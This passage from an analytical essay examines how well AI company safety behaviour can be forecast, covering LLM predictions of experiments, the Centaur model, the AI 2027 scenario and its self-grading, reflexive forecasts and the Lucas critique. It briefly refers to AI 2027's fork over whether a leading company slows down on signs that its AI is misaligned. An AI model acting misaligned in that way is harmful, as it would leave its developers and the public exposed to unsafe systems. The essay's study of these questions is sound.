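
### What researchers can predict well

Average behaviour in experiments is much easier to predict. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with American participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was just as high for studies that had not been published when OpenAI trained the model, so memorisation doesn't explain it. Human experts can also predict such results. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), 208 academics forecast how hard people would work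 at a dull typing task under various incentives, and their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with actual effort.

A high correlation means that larger predicted effects tend to go with larger real ones, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. These experiments also average over hundreds of people who decide separately, so individual quirks mostly cancel. If each of 300 people has an even chance of choosing Unsafe, the share who do so will typically differ from 50 percent by about 3 points. With six companies, even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly will typically be off by about 20 points.

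*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict individual choices. The researchers made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. On participants whose choices it had not seen, Centaur beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared. On average, it gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 percent for the specialised models.

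Centaur also kept its advantage somewhat outside its training: when Binz and colleagues gave a familiar task a new story, when they added a third option to a two-option task, and when they tested it on logic problems unlike anything in the training data. They report good results on several other kinds of task, including economic games.

Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's behavior by reproducing how they think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven, and would produce reaction times of a millisecond. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give one particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original task, so it must have relied partly on patterns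 in the sequence of answers.

That is a warning for forecasters, because patterns in past answers are useful while people keep doing the same kind of task but may be useless when an executive faces a decision nobody has faced before. Centaur would be worth trying on the £2 race, where ordinary language models were poor substitutes for people. Even if it worked there, it would be predicting the choices of online volunteers rather than executives.

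### Forecasts of what AI companies would do

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a leading American company races a Chinese rival. The group checked its predictions for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

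This is a respectable result for such a detailed scenario, and few forecasters check their own work in public. But the group graded its own forecasts, and it is much easier to be generous about whether a description fits than about whether a number does. The grades also mix technical progress with business and politics, so they don't measure how well the group predicts safety neglect. The scenario gives no single forecast of the decision that matters most here, whether the leading company slows down to deal with signs that its AI is misaligned or races on. It splits in 2027 into two endings, one for each choice.

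Companies also forecast their own behavior when they promise to do something by a date. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. The delay doesn't necessarily support the race models, because companies also miss paperwork deadlines for reasons unrelated to competition. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which counts against anyone who took the pledge as a prediction, but the withdrawal doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the conditions for pausing had been met.

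A good forecasting question specifies the action, the deadline and who will judge the answer. "Will OpenAI train no new frontier model for 30 consecutive days before July?" would be suitable if someone could check the answer. A few correct answers prove little, so a test needs many such questions. A researcher would need about 47 resolved questions to show reliably that a model with 70 percent accuracy is better than a coin flip. The comparison of race models with events from 2023 to 2026 included only six predictions.

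### When people read the forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about companies may change the behavior it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. AI developers already explain their policies in the language of race models. Politicians also read forecasts; US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

Two papers from 1954 show when a published forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* deals with economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* deals with election forecasts.

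Suppose AI companies would test their next models for six weeks if nobody published a forecast. A low published forecast embarrasses them into testing longer, so that a forecast of $p$ weeks leads to

$$f(p) = 12 - \frac{p}{2}$$

weeks of testing. A forecaster who publishes the private estimate of six weeks will see nine. A forecast of eight weeks leads to exactly eight, so the only forecast that survives publication is one that would have been wrong if kept secret.

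A forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists whenever the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and the reaction has no sudden jumps. The outcome can't be below the lowest possible forecast or above the highest. Because it changes without jumps as the forecast moves from lowest to highest, the two must be equal at some point.

When behavior changes abruptly in response to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. If a company always does the opposite of what forecasters say, no published yes-or-no forecast about it can be right, but a probability might be. If the company's chance of pausing falls at a constant rate from 1 to 0 as the published probability of a pause rises from 0 to 1, a forecast of 50 percent is correct.

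The proof shows that a suitable forecast exists, but not how to find it. The forecaster has to know $f$, which means knowing how companies react to forecasts as well as to one another. There may also be more than one solution, just as some of the economic models had several equilibria. Suppose everyone in Granovetter's altered crowd, where only one person rioted, believes a published forecast and acts on it. A forecast of one rioter will be right, and so will a forecast of 100. But a forecast of two brings out three people, whose example brings out a fourth, and eventually everyone joins.

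A widely believed forecast that every laboratory will race could help keep them all racing, so its accuracy would be weak evidence for the model behind it. A forecast of safety neglect could also make itself look wrong by frightening companies into more testing.

### When the rules change

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem that arises even if nobody reads the forecast. A statistical relationship in past data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time. When a government changes the policy, people change their expectations, and the relationship may disappear. In the usual example, higher inflation once went with lower unemployment, but when governments accepted more inflation, workers and companies came to expect it and the effect on unemployment faded.

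Similarly, a forecaster might find that AI companies have usually answered a rival's release within three months, then use that figure to predict the effect of compulsory audits. But each company would learn more about the others' progress from the audits, and a company that knows it is comfortably ahead may not hurry. Lucas's argument would also lead us to expect the unstable reaction coefficients in military spending.

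Economists usually respond by modelling the goals and constraints behind the behaviour, in the hope that these stay the same when policies change. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh do this, since their laboratories look ahead and would respond to a new rule, which is an advantage over fitting a curve to past releases. But this approach works only if the modeller has identified the laboratories' goals correctly, and rivalry may change those goals, as it did among the boys in Sherif's experiment.

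### What more data could fix

Better records would remove some of these difficulties. If AI companies reported their testing time and safety compute every month in a standard form, forecasters could at least build a decent benchmark and notice when a company departs from it. Surveys could ask executives how many rivals would have to slow down before they would too, though they might answer strategically. Newer data and a shorter horizon may explain why social scientists improved from one trend to five in their second tournament. But the Fragile Families teams had nearly 13,000 variables and still predicted poorly, so more data doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Those variables may have been the wrong ones, and it isn't obvious which variables would help predict what an AI company will do.

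Near a tipping point, even good measurements may not be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose a survey identifies each company's threshold correctly nine times out of ten. With six companies, it gets all of them right only 53 percent of the time. In the table of made-up groups, a single wrong threshold made the difference between six companies slowing down and only one. Farther from a tipping point, the same errors might not change the outcome, so forecasters could usefully report how close they think the group is to tipping.

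Surveys can collect more detail about six developers, but the small number of companies would still limit forecasts. The companies' past decisions also all concern systems less capable than the ones they are racing to build.

Researchers who only want to test a model can avoid reflexivity by writing down the forecast, having an independent person date and seal it, and opening it after the event. But nobody can use a sealed forecast to prevent the outcome, and most people who forecast an AI race hope their forecasts will help prevent it.
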